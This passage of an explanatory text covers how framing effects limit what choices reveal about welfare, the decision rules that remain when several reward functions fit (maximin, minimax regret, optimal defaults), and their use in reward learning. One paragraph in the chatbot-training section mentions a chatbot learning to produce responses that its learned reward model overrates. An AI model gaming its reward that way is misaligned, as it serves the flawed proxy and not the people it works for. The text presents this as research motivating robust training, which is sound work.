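An analyst who is unsure how frames distort a person's choices can observe the person choosing in another frame. The new choices may shrink the identified set, enlarge it or leave it unchanged, depending on the linking assumption.

### A third list

In the running example, the person displays the ranking *a*, *b*, *c* when *a* comes first and *b*, *a*, *c* when *b* comes first. Suppose the analyst now shows the options in the order *c*, *a*, *b* to two people who both have the welfare ranking *a*, *b*, *c* and made the same choices in the earlier frames.

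One chooser is a limited searcher who sees a single option on the first page. Putting *c* on that page moves it to the top, so the displayed ranking is *c*, *a*, *b*. The other is a satisficer for whom the top two options are good enough. Since *a* comes before *b* on the new list, the satisficer displays the ranking *a*, *b*, *c*.

The table shows how many of the six strict rankings remain as the analyst adds frames.

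| Linking assumption | *a* first | Adding *b* first | Adding *c* first (searcher) | Adding *c* first (satisficer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every frame shows the welfare ranking | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rewards respect P\* | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| One unknown frame shows the welfare ranking | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| The best-fitting ranking is right (frames equally common) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The person is a limited searcher | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
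| The person is a satisficer with k = 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

For the searcher, adding the third frame leaves P\* empty. The choices in that frame rank *c* above both *a* and *b*, and the choices in the earlier frames already conflicted over *a* and *b*, so every ranking is now possible. An analyst who knows that this person is a limited searcher can infer the whole ranking from the same choices, because someone with the ranking *b*, *a*, *c* would have displayed *c*, *b*, *a*.

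For the satisficer, P\* still ranks *a* and *b* above *c*. The satisficing model still allows *a* and *b* in either order, and frame cancellation implies that it always will.

The third frame does at least distinguish the two models. When *c* is alone on the first page, the satisficer passes over it, which limited search can't explain. The searcher now takes *c* first even though it was not good enough on the earlier lists, and satisficing can't explain that change.

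### Why the sets move in opposite directions

A new frame can remove comparisons from P\* but never add any, so it can't add constraints on the reward function. Every reward function in the identified set therefore stays in it, and the set may grow.

When the analyst knows how each frame distorts choices, each new frame adds a condition that welfare rankings must satisfy. Adding frames can therefore remove rankings from the identified set but never restore them. Observing someone in a new environment narrows the feasible reward set in the same way.

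Benkert and Netzer attribute the difference to why several rankings remain. In their model, the analyst doesn't know enough yet, and more data can help. Under P\*, several rankings remain because the person's choices conflict, and no further choice can undo a conflict.

A smaller set isn't always better, because it can exclude the true ranking. Suppose the person in the searcher's column really ranks *c*, *a*, *b* and read only the third list carefully. An analyst who wrongly assumes limited search will conclude that the ranking is *a*, *b*, *c*, and won't be able to detect the error from the data. Under Naik and Reck's assumption that one of the frames shows the welfare ranking, adding the third frame brings the true ranking into the set. The set built from P\* also contains the true ranking only after the third frame is added, because the first two frames both put *c* last.

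The rule that a known distortion can only shrink the set has an exception. Benkert and Netzer consider frames that the analyst can't fully observe, such as how high a satisficer's standards are on a given day. Suppose a person's choices rank *a*, *b* and *c* in the order they are listed. If the analyst knows that exactly two options are good enough, two welfare rankings remain. If all three might have been good enough that day, all six remain, because anyone with such low standards follows the list. Observing the person in another known frame shrinks the set, but allowing that an unseen frame may have affected choices already in the data can enlarge it.

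Best-fitting rankings follow neither pattern. In the searcher's case, the analyst starts with one best ranking, then has a tie between two. If the analyst adds another list that starts with *b*, the searcher displays *b*, *a*, *c* a second time, and that becomes the single best ranking.

For the satisficer, the third list breaks the tie in favour of *a* only because it puts *a* before *b*. The list *c*, *b*, *a* would have broken it in favour of *b*. The method picks one of the two options even though neither list shows which one the satisficer prefers.

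### Three frames and a whole population

How a new frame changes population bounds depends on how much agreement between frames the analyst requires before trusting a choice. Goldin and Reck consider frames the analyst can order by how strongly they push people towards option 1. They extend monotonicity to every pair of frames, so that anyone who chooses option 1 in one frame also chooses it in every frame that pushes harder towards it.

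With three frames, let Y(0), Y(1) and Y(2) be the shares of people who choose option 1 in frames 0, 1 and 2. Under monotonicity, there are four kinds of people. In the privacy example, suppose frame 0 is the opt-in policy, frame 1 is the opt-out policy, and frame 2 is an opt-out policy with a hard-to-find refusal form. The shares of customers who let the company use their data are 40, 65 and 80 percent.

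| Choice in frames 0, 1 and 2 | Share of people | Privacy example |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 in all three | Y(0) | 40% |
| Option 1 in frames 1 and 2 only | Y(1) − Y(0) | 25% |
| Option 1 in frame 2 only | Y(2) − Y(1) | 15% |
| Option 0 in all three | 1 − Y(2) | 20% |

Goldin and Reck assume that a choice reveals a preference only if the person would make it in every observed frame. The people in the two middle rows could then prefer either option, so the share who prefer option 1 lies between Y(0) and Y(2). Adding the hidden form therefore widens the bounds from 40–65 percent to 40–80 percent. A new frame whose push lies between those of two existing frames doesn't change the bounds, because they depend only on the most extreme frames.

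The analyst may be willing to trust agreement between fewer frames. If choosing the same option in frames 0 and 1 is enough to reveal a preference, the 15 percent who share only when the form is hard to find must prefer not to share, since they refused in both. If agreement between frames 1 and 2 is enough, the 25 percent in the second row must prefer to share.

| Agreement that reveals a preference | Share who prefer option 1 | Privacy example |
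|---|---|---|
| All three frames | Y(0) to Y(2) | 40–80% |
| Frames 0 and 1 | Y(0) to Y(1) | 40–65% |
| Frames 1 and 2 | Y(1) to Y(2) | 65–80% |
| Either pair | Exactly Y(1) | 65% |

The impressive result in the last row amounts to assuming that everyone chooses what they prefer in frame 1, which is hard to believe when frame 1 is an opt-out policy. Agreement between the two opt-out policies is also weak evidence, because both push customers towards sharing. Agreement between frames that push in opposite directions is more convincing, which favours the second row. In that row, the hidden form adds nothing to what the analyst already knew.

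With four frames, trusting every neighbouring pair can lead to a contradiction. Someone who refuses in the two frames that push least and shares in the two that push most would have to prefer refusing to sharing and also sharing to refusing.

The simpler form in the earlier privacy example narrowed the bounds because it worked like a pair of milder frames between the two existing ones. The analyst trusted the choices of people who chose the same option under both milder frames, even if the usual form would have swayed them. Goldin and Reck point out this connection.

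The approach also covers frames that differ in several features, such as both the default and the order of the options. The analyst compares the frame in which every feature favours option 1 with the frame in which every feature favours option 0. This requires each feature to shift choices in the same direction whatever the other features are. The requirement would fail if making an option the default made people more likely to choose it when it came first but less likely when it came last.

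### Can new frames dissolve every comparison?

One contrary choice removes a comparison from P\*, so two frames that produce exactly opposite rankings leave it empty. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that if the evidence covers every conceivable situation, choice may be nearly useless as a guide to welfare. With no restriction on frames, an analyst can imagine a presentation confusing or manipulative enough to reverse any choice.

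Comparisons can survive if there is a limit to what frames can do. Suppose that in frame f the person chooses as if each option x were worth u(x) + s(x, f), where the shift s(x, f) is never below −e or above e. If u(x) − u(y) > 2e, then in every frame

u(x) + s(x, f) ≥ u(x) − e > u(y) + e ≥ u(y) + s(y, f).

The person therefore never chooses y when x is available, so x P\* y holds no matter how many frames the analyst includes. The limit is 2e rather than e because one frame can make x look worse and y look better at the same time.

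If the analyst admits every frame of this kind, a gap u(x) − u(y) of 2e or less is too small to keep x strictly preferred to y in all of them. Some frame lowers the utility of x by e and raises that of y by e. In that frame y is worth at least as much as x, so the person is willing to choose y from the pair.

Suppose three options are worth 10, 7 and 1, and no frame shifts an option by more than 2. P\* will always rank the options worth 10 and 7 above the one worth 1, because those gaps exceed 4. As frames are added, it will eventually stop ranking the option worth 10 above the one worth 7, because that gap is only 3. Unlike the earlier theorem about small anomalies, this result is useful even when there are only a few separate options and people reverse some of their choices.

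The analyst still has to justify the value of e. A reversal between x and y shows that e is at least half the gap between them, but no amount of data can rule out a larger shift under an untried frame.

### When only dominance survives

Anchors may not have such a limit. In the general form of Bernheim and Rangel's anchoring model, the utility of y dollars and an amount z of some good is u(y) + d·v(z), where u and v are increasing. Suppose the analyst admits every positive value of d, and compares the bundle (y₁, z₁) with the bundle (y₂, z₂). Let

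A = u(y₁) − u(y₂) and B = v(z₁) − v(z₂).

The person chooses (y₁, z₁) over (y₂, z₂) in frame d if A + dB > 0. P\* ranks (y₁, z₁) higher only if this holds for every positive d.

- If A is negative, A + dB is negative when d is close enough to zero.
- If B is negative, A + dB is negative when d is large enough.
- If neither is negative and at least one is positive, A + dB is positive for every d.

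So P\* ranks (y₁, z₁) above (y₂, z₂) only if the first bundle *dominates* the second, meaning that it contains at least as much of both money and the good, and more of at least one. P\* no longer ranks two bundles when one contains more money and the other contains more of the good.

If d has a lowest and a highest value, P\* can still settle some trade-offs. Because A + dB changes linearly with d, a comparison that holds at both extreme anchors also holds at every anchor between them. In the earlier example, where d ran from 1 to 2 and P\* left prices from $10 to $20 unsettled, adding an anchor with d = 1.5 would change nothing, but one with d = 5 would extend the unsettled range to $50. If every positive d is possible, P\* doesn't rank buying above not buying even at a price of one cent.

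### How far do anchors move people?

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product, and their answers could commit them to a real purchase. The fifth of students with the highest two-digit numbers would pay an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for the fifth with the lowest.

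If anchors can move one person that far, P\* would leave open whether to buy the keyboard at any price between about $16 and $56. However, more than 95 percent of the students valued the keyboard above a trackball, and a highly rated wine above an ordinary one. The anchoring model predicts this, because changing d changes a product's dollar value but not which of two products has the higher v.

Comparisons between different kinds of product look less secure. Students with the lowest numbers would pay slightly more for the chocolates than for the trackball, while those with the highest numbers would pay less for the chocolates. Each group had only about 11 people, so this reversal may be due to chance.

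People may not know what a keyboard should cost, so Ariely and colleagues had 90 other students listen to an unpleasant noise and then name the payment they would need to hear it again. The anchor again came from their social security numbers. Students with anchors above the median asked for an average of $5.76, and the others asked for $3.55. But the anchor had no detectable effect on how annoying students ranked the noise compared with ten everyday nuisances, such as missing a bus.

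Another experiment suggests that the first anchor a person sees can hide how much anchors matter. Forty-four students priced three different noises after seeing anchors of 10, 50 and 90 cents, in either rising or falling order. For the last noise, the students who had started with 10 cents asked for an average of 45 cents, even though they had just seen the 90-cent anchor, while those who had started with 90 cents asked for 63. If the first anchor has a lasting effect, later prices will look consistent with each other, and P\* will rank more than it would if the analyst could see how the person would have answered after a different first anchor.

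Anchoring in general is well established. *50 Years of Anchoring*, a meta-analysis of 2,603 effect sizes, found an average difference of 0.82 standard deviations between high and low anchors. The published version, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, reports that the effect stays large after adjusting for extensive publication bias. But it also finds evidence that the effect is smaller or absent when the anchor is a random number or people have incentives to answer carefully.

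Both conditions applied in the keyboard experiment. A large later experiment asked people whether they would sell a bottle of wine at an obviously random price and found no anchoring effect. The $16 to $56 range is therefore probably much too wide for most purchases, and it doesn't support treating d as unlimited.

### Dominance that people can't see

Dominance holds under every anchor in the model because people always want more of both goods. Under real frames, it depends on people noticing it. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, tested this with lotteries in which the colour of a marble determined the prize. In each, 90 percent of the marbles were white and paid nothing. The table shows the other marbles.

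| Lottery | Red | Green | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% win $45 | 1% win $30 | 1% lose $15 | 2% lose $15 |
| B | 6% win $45 | 1% win $45 | 1% lose $10 | 2% lose $15 |
| C | 6% win $45 | 1% win $30 | – | 3% lose $15 |
| D | 7% win $45 | 1% lose $10 | – | 2% lose $15 |

Lottery B is at least as good as A for every colour, and all 88 people who compared them chose B. Lottery C is A with its two $15 losses combined, and D is B with its two $45 wins combined. So D is better than C, but this is harder to see in the table because a green marble wins $30 in C and loses $10 in D. Of the 124 people who compared C and D, 58 percent chose C, even though one in ten of them would play their chosen lottery for real money.

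If the two groups were otherwise alike, more than half of these people would choose the better lottery in one display and the worse one in the other. An analyst who admits both displays would have to leave the lotteries unranked for each of those people, so P\* can fail to rank a lottery above one it dominates.

This finding has held up better than the one about random anchors. *Testing Critical Properties of Decision Making on the Internet* found systematic violations of dominance among both 1,224 internet users and 124 undergraduates, though more educated people made fewer. *Surprisingly robust violations of stochastic dominance despite splitting training* (Quispe-Torreblanca, Stewart and Birnbaum, 2025) found that violations persisted even after people were trained to split combined outcomes apart.

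The combined display can also produce choices that some models of distortion rule out. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues note that cumulative prospect theory, a leading account of how people misjudge risks, doesn't allow violations of dominance, while some rival theories do. If an analyst uses cumulative prospect theory as the linking assumption and takes a choice of C over D at face value, the identified set becomes empty, whereas under P\* the same choice makes the set larger.

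The analyst can restore the ranking of B over A by excluding the combined display on the grounds that people misunderstood it. The evidence that they did is unusually good, because nobody who could compare the lotteries colour by colour chose the worse one.

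## Choosing an action when several rewards remain possible

An employer who enrols staff in a pension has to set a default contribution rate, even if the staff's choices leave several reward functions possible. If one rate is best under all of them, the employer can pick it. Otherwise, the employer needs a rule for weighing the possible reward functions against each other, and most such rules require more than a ranking of the rates under each function.

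### The main rules

Let R be the set of reward functions that remain possible. The *regret* of an option x under a reward function r is max r(y) − r(x), the difference between the highest reward of any available option y and the reward of x.

| Rule | Formula | What it needs beyond rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid dominated options | Reject x if some y has r(y) > r(x) for every r in R | Nothing |
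| Maximise the worst case (maximin) | Choose x with the highest min r(x) over R | Reward levels that are comparable across R |
| Minimise the largest regret | Choose x with the lowest max regret over R | Reward differences that are comparable across R |
| Average with a prior | Choose x with the highest Σ p(r)·r(x) | Comparable differences, and a probability p(r) for each r |
| Ask first | Ask if G(R) − max(G(R₁), G(R₂)) exceeds the cost of asking | Comparable differences, and a cost on the same scale |

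In the last row, G(R) is the lowest maximum regret the analyst can achieve, and R₁ and R₂ are the sets that would remain after a "yes" or a "no".

### A compromise between two frames

Suppose a person's choices in two frames fit the utilities below. The analyst assumes that one frame shows the person's true reward but doesn't know which.

| Option | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Worst case | Equal-weight average | Largest regret |
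|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| m | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| b | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The two frames rank the options in opposite orders, so P\* ranks no pair of options and no option is dominated. When all three are available, the person takes *a* in frame 1 and *b* in frame 2, and never takes *m*. Yet *m* has the best worst case and the smallest maximum regret, and it has the highest expected reward as long as each frame has more than a 20 percent chance of being right. Choosing *m* loses 2 whichever frame is right, while choosing *a* loses 10 if frame 2 is right. Finding out which frame is right would cut the largest regret from 2 to 0, so it is worth doing if it reduces reward by less than 2.

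A stricter version of the dominance rule keeps only options that are best under some possible reward. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) uses "nondominated" in this sense. The stricter rule would reject *m* unless the analyst also counts the average of the two rewards as possible.

The example relies on having just two candidate rewards. Because P\* is empty, an analyst who admits every reward that respects it excludes none. Even if the analyst scales each reward to run from 0 to 1, any option could be the worst, so every option has a largest regret of 1.

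### Why choices don't fix the scale

The person's choices among *a*, *m* and *b* would be the same if *m* were worth 1 in both frames instead of 8. The largest regret from *m* would then be 9, which is still less than 10, so the regret rule would favour an option that is nearly the worst whichever frame is right. (Tossing a coin between *a* and *b* would be better, with an expected regret of 5 in either case.)

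Choices between gambles can distinguish these cases. If *m* is worth 8 in frame 1, the person is indifferent between *m* and a gamble with an 80 percent chance of *a* and a 20 percent chance of *b*. But the analyst can still multiply all the utilities in one frame by a positive number, or add a constant to them, without contradicting these choices.

| Change to frame 2's utilities | Maximin | Smallest maximum regret | Equal-weight average |
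|---|---|---|---|
| None | m | m | m |
| Multiply by 10 | m | b | b |
| Add 10 | a | m | m |

Multiplying by 10 means assuming that ten times as much is at stake if frame 2 is right. The person's choices within either frame cannot confirm or refute that assumption. Naik and Reck liken the problem to comparing the utilities of different people.

An analyst could set the best option to 1 and the worst to 0 in each frame, but this assumes that the stakes are equal across frames. Money provides a common scale if a dollar is worth the same to the person in both frames. That assumption seems reasonable when only a default changes. It is much less reasonable for anchors, which change how much people will pay for the same thing.

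### Does the compromise respect the person?

Giving someone *m*, an option they never pick from the full menu, looks like overruling them. If their choices in one of the two frames reflect the true reward, the analyst even knows that *m* isn't the best option.

Choosing such an option can still be sensible. The philosopher Frank Jackson describes a doctor with three drugs for a skin complaint. One will partly relieve it. Of the other two, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell which is which. The doctor should give the first drug, despite knowing that it isn't the best one.

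The person's choices also give *m* some support. They would take *m* over *b* in frame 1 and over *a* in frame 2, so *m* is their second choice in both frames.

The comparison with the doctor assumes there is a fact about which option is better for the person. Sugden suggests there may be no such fact. If there isn't, *m* is only the planner's compromise and doesn't protect anyone from an error. Where possible, a planner could make *m* the default and leave the other options available, though the new default is a third frame and may itself keep people at *m*.

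### Defaults when the cost of opting out is ambiguous

Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, study a case where money provides the scale. People behave as if choosing anything other than the default d had a cost γ, so they choose x to maximise

u(x) − γ·1[x ≠ d],

where 1[x ≠ d] is 1 if x isn't the default and 0 if it is. Their welfare is

u(x) − πγ·1[x ≠ d],

where π is the share of the apparent cost that really makes them worse off. If opting out takes effort and people judge that effort correctly, π is 1. If they simply fail to consider the other options, π is 0. Choices can reveal u and γ but not π, which doesn't affect behaviour.

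Suppose the best plan is worth $500 more to a worker than the default, but the worker stays with the default because they act as if opting out costs $2,000. Forcing them to choose changes their welfare by $500 − $2,000π, where π is the share of the $2,000 that counts toward welfare. This is a gain of $500 if π is 0 and a loss of $1,500 if π is 1. Goldin and Reck prove that, unless everyone wants the same option, requiring an active choice is the best policy if π is low enough for everyone and the worst if it is high enough.

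When the model is applied to a firm that adds 50 cents to every dollar employees contribute, up to 6 percent of pay, the best default contribution between 0 and 15 percent is 6 percent for every value of π. An employer choosing only among those defaults therefore needs no rule for handling the ambiguity. But if the employer can also require employees to make a choice, doing so is better when π is below 0.08.

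For an employee on the median salary of $40,000, the average apparent cost of opting out was $2,028. Eight percent of that is about $160, or more than eight hours' pay. Goldin and Reck suspect that opting out takes less time than that, which favours requiring a choice.

The table shows average losses as a percentage of annual pay, compared with an ideal in which everyone gets their favourite option at no cost.

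| Policy | π = 0 | π = 1 | Average over all π from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 percent default | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Required choice | 0 | 4.4 | 2.3 |

The largest regret is about 0.4 percent of pay for the default and 3.9 percent for required choice. Maximin, minimax regret and an even prior therefore all favour the default, although Goldin and Reck's guess about π favours required choice.

I'd be wrong to treat the even prior as neutral.

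Losses here rise linearly with π, so only the prior's mean matters. A uniform prior has a mean of 0.5, far above the threshold of 0.08. A planner who thinks opting out really costs a few hours' pay should use a prior with a much lower mean.

The result also depends on employees choosing well when they make an active choice. If they would save too little, a default can help by raising their savings. In Goldin and Reck's model, once active choosers save about 7 percent less than they should, requiring a choice is never the best policy, even if π is 0.

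### Asking only the questions that matter

Researchers in reward learning face the same decision when they must choose a policy without knowing the reward. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) minimises the largest regret and uses the result to decide what to ask next. Regan and Boutilier prefer regret to maximin because regret counts a low reward against a policy only if another policy would have done better under the same reward function.

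An analyst can ask questions of the form "Is r(s, a) at least b?" by posing each as a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. One strategy is to ask about the reward with the widest range of possible values. A better strategy is to also consider how often the current policy, or the rival policy that would cause the most regret, would collect that reward.

In simulations of 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, the better strategy found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, with about 68 percent of the original uncertainty about the rewards remaining. In a larger problem about allocating computing resources, regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12 percent of the 900 combinations of state and action.

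An analyst can therefore often act well without knowing most of the reward function. But the simulated users answered every question from one fixed reward function. If users' answers depended on how the questions were worded, there might be no reward function consistent with all of them.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence of what the designer wants. In the paper's example, a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target and staying off the grass, but never thinks about lava because the training maps have none. Rewards that penalise lava and rewards that ignore it produce the same behaviour on those maps, so the robot should consider both possible.

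"Inverse Reward Design" samples possible reward functions and has the robot plan for the worst case among them. The robot reliably avoided lava in simple maps where it could identify the terrain directly, but did less well when it had to rely on a classifier that had never seen lava. Averaging over the rewards would have ignored the uncertainty, because maximising expected reward is the same as planning with the average reward function. But planning for the worst case also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold.

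### Measuring how much the ambiguity could cost

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, generalise the worst-case approach. The analyst specifies a loss L(r, x) for taking decision x when r is the true reward, and then chooses x to achieve

min over x of max over r in R of L(r, x).

They call this minimum the *uninformativeness* of the data for the task. If it is too high, the analyst must collect more data or accept a weaker guarantee.

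One task is to estimate how much better one policy is than another. If the possible differences run from m to M, the midpoint, (M + m)/2, minimizes the largest possible error, which is then (M − m)/2. A small driving example used one demonstration and five comparisons from a simulated person. The difference could be anything from −0.62 to 1.02, so the midpoint was 0.20 and the largest possible error was 0.82. The true difference was 0.39. Picking an arbitrary reward from the set could have doubled the largest possible error to 1.64. Since the range includes zero, the data didn't show which policy was better.

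When the task is to output a reward function, the safest one may lie outside the feasible set. It is then a compromise like *m*, chosen because it is never too far from the true reward, though it can't be exactly right.

When frames contradict each other, this method produces a false tie between *a* and *b*, because it keeps only rewards that satisfy all the data. The estimated difference and the uninformativeness are then both zero, which suggests that the analyst has nothing left to learn. Lazzati and Metelli's guarantees for their algorithm exclude this case, because they require some reward to satisfy every constraint by some margin. To make the choice robust to framing, the analyst has to include the rewards from each frame in the set before applying the rule.

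### Regret in chatbot training

A chatbot trained on a learned reward may learn to produce responses that the reward model overrates. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, allow the true scores for each prompt to differ from the learned ones by a total of up to δ. They train the chatbot to minimise its largest regret over all such scores.

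Suppose two responses have learned scores of 1 and 0, and δ is 2. To maximise the worst case, the chatbot should give each response half the time, even though the first scored higher. To minimise the largest regret, it should give the first response 75 percent of the time. The expected regret is then 0.75 whether the second response's true score is 2 or the first's is 3.

When there are many possible responses, the method adds a bonus to those that score well but that the chatbot rarely gives. Wang and colleagues tested it on a small language model, using a separate reward model as the judge. The table shows each method's best improvement over the starting model, averaged over five runs.

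| Training method | Best improvement |
|---|---|
| Minimise the largest regret | 1.43 |
| GRPO, a standard method | 1.27 |
| PPO, another standard method | 1.20 |
| Maximise the worst case | 0.79 |

Worst-case training did worse than training that made no allowance for errors in the reward. Wang and colleagues also prove that minimising regret does at least as well as maximising the worst case if the learned scores rank the responses correctly. An unrecorded frame can make the scores rank them incorrectly, and the proof then doesn't apply.

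In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) guard only against errors in people's preferences. They argue that more data is unlikely to remove these errors. If a share q of labels favours one response, their method allows the true share to differ from q by up to √(ρq(1 − q)), where ρ sets the degree of caution. With ρ at 0.04, the allowed difference is 10 percentage points when the labels are evenly split and 6 when they are split 90 to 10. This discourages strong conclusions from divided labels. But if nearly all the labels come from one frame, they may agree closely and still be wrong, and the method will then allow for only a small error.

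### Does caution favour the status quo?

One objection to this caution is that it favours the status quo, which is itself a frame. This objection can be right for maximin. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the analyst gives one option a value of zero under every reward, maximin selects that option unless another is better under all those rewards.

In the example with two frames, suppose *a* is the current default and the analyst measures each option's reward as a gain or loss from *a*. The worst cases are then 0 for *a*, −2 for *m* and −10 for *b*, so the analyst picks *a*. If *b* is the default, the analyst picks *b* by the same reasoning. Measuring from the default therefore reproduces the default effect that caused the contradiction.

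One reply is to minimize the largest regret, since regret doesn't change when the analyst adds a constant to a reward function. This rule selects *m* whichever option is the default, but its selection can depend on which other options are available. Suppose a new option is worth −10 in frame 1 and 20 in frame 2. The largest regret is now 12 for *m*, 10 for *b*, and 20 for both *a* and the new option. The rule now selects *b* instead of *m*, even though it doesn't select the new option. Adding a decoy can change a shopper's choice in a similar way.

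Another response is to justify the choice of baseline. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several, including the robot's starting position, which makes the robot stay put when it is very unsure of the reward. Comparing with typical behaviour in training worked best in their tests, though they expect the right baseline to depend on the situation. When framings contradict each other, it is harder to find a baseline that doesn't favour one of them.

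The agent can also ask the designer follow-up questions. This works well when information is missing, for example because the designer didn't consider that the agent might encounter lava. It is less helpful when the answers depend on how the analyst frames the question. For some choosers, such as satisficers, who take the first acceptable option, asking in another framing would not reveal which option is better.

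The most convincing reply is to treat doing nothing as another option, with its own losses. In Goldin and Reck's pension example, the cautious rules favour enrolling everyone at 6 percent over leaving employees out of the plan, because the model puts a dollar value on what employees lose by staying at a bad default. Two contradictory rankings alone can't determine that value.
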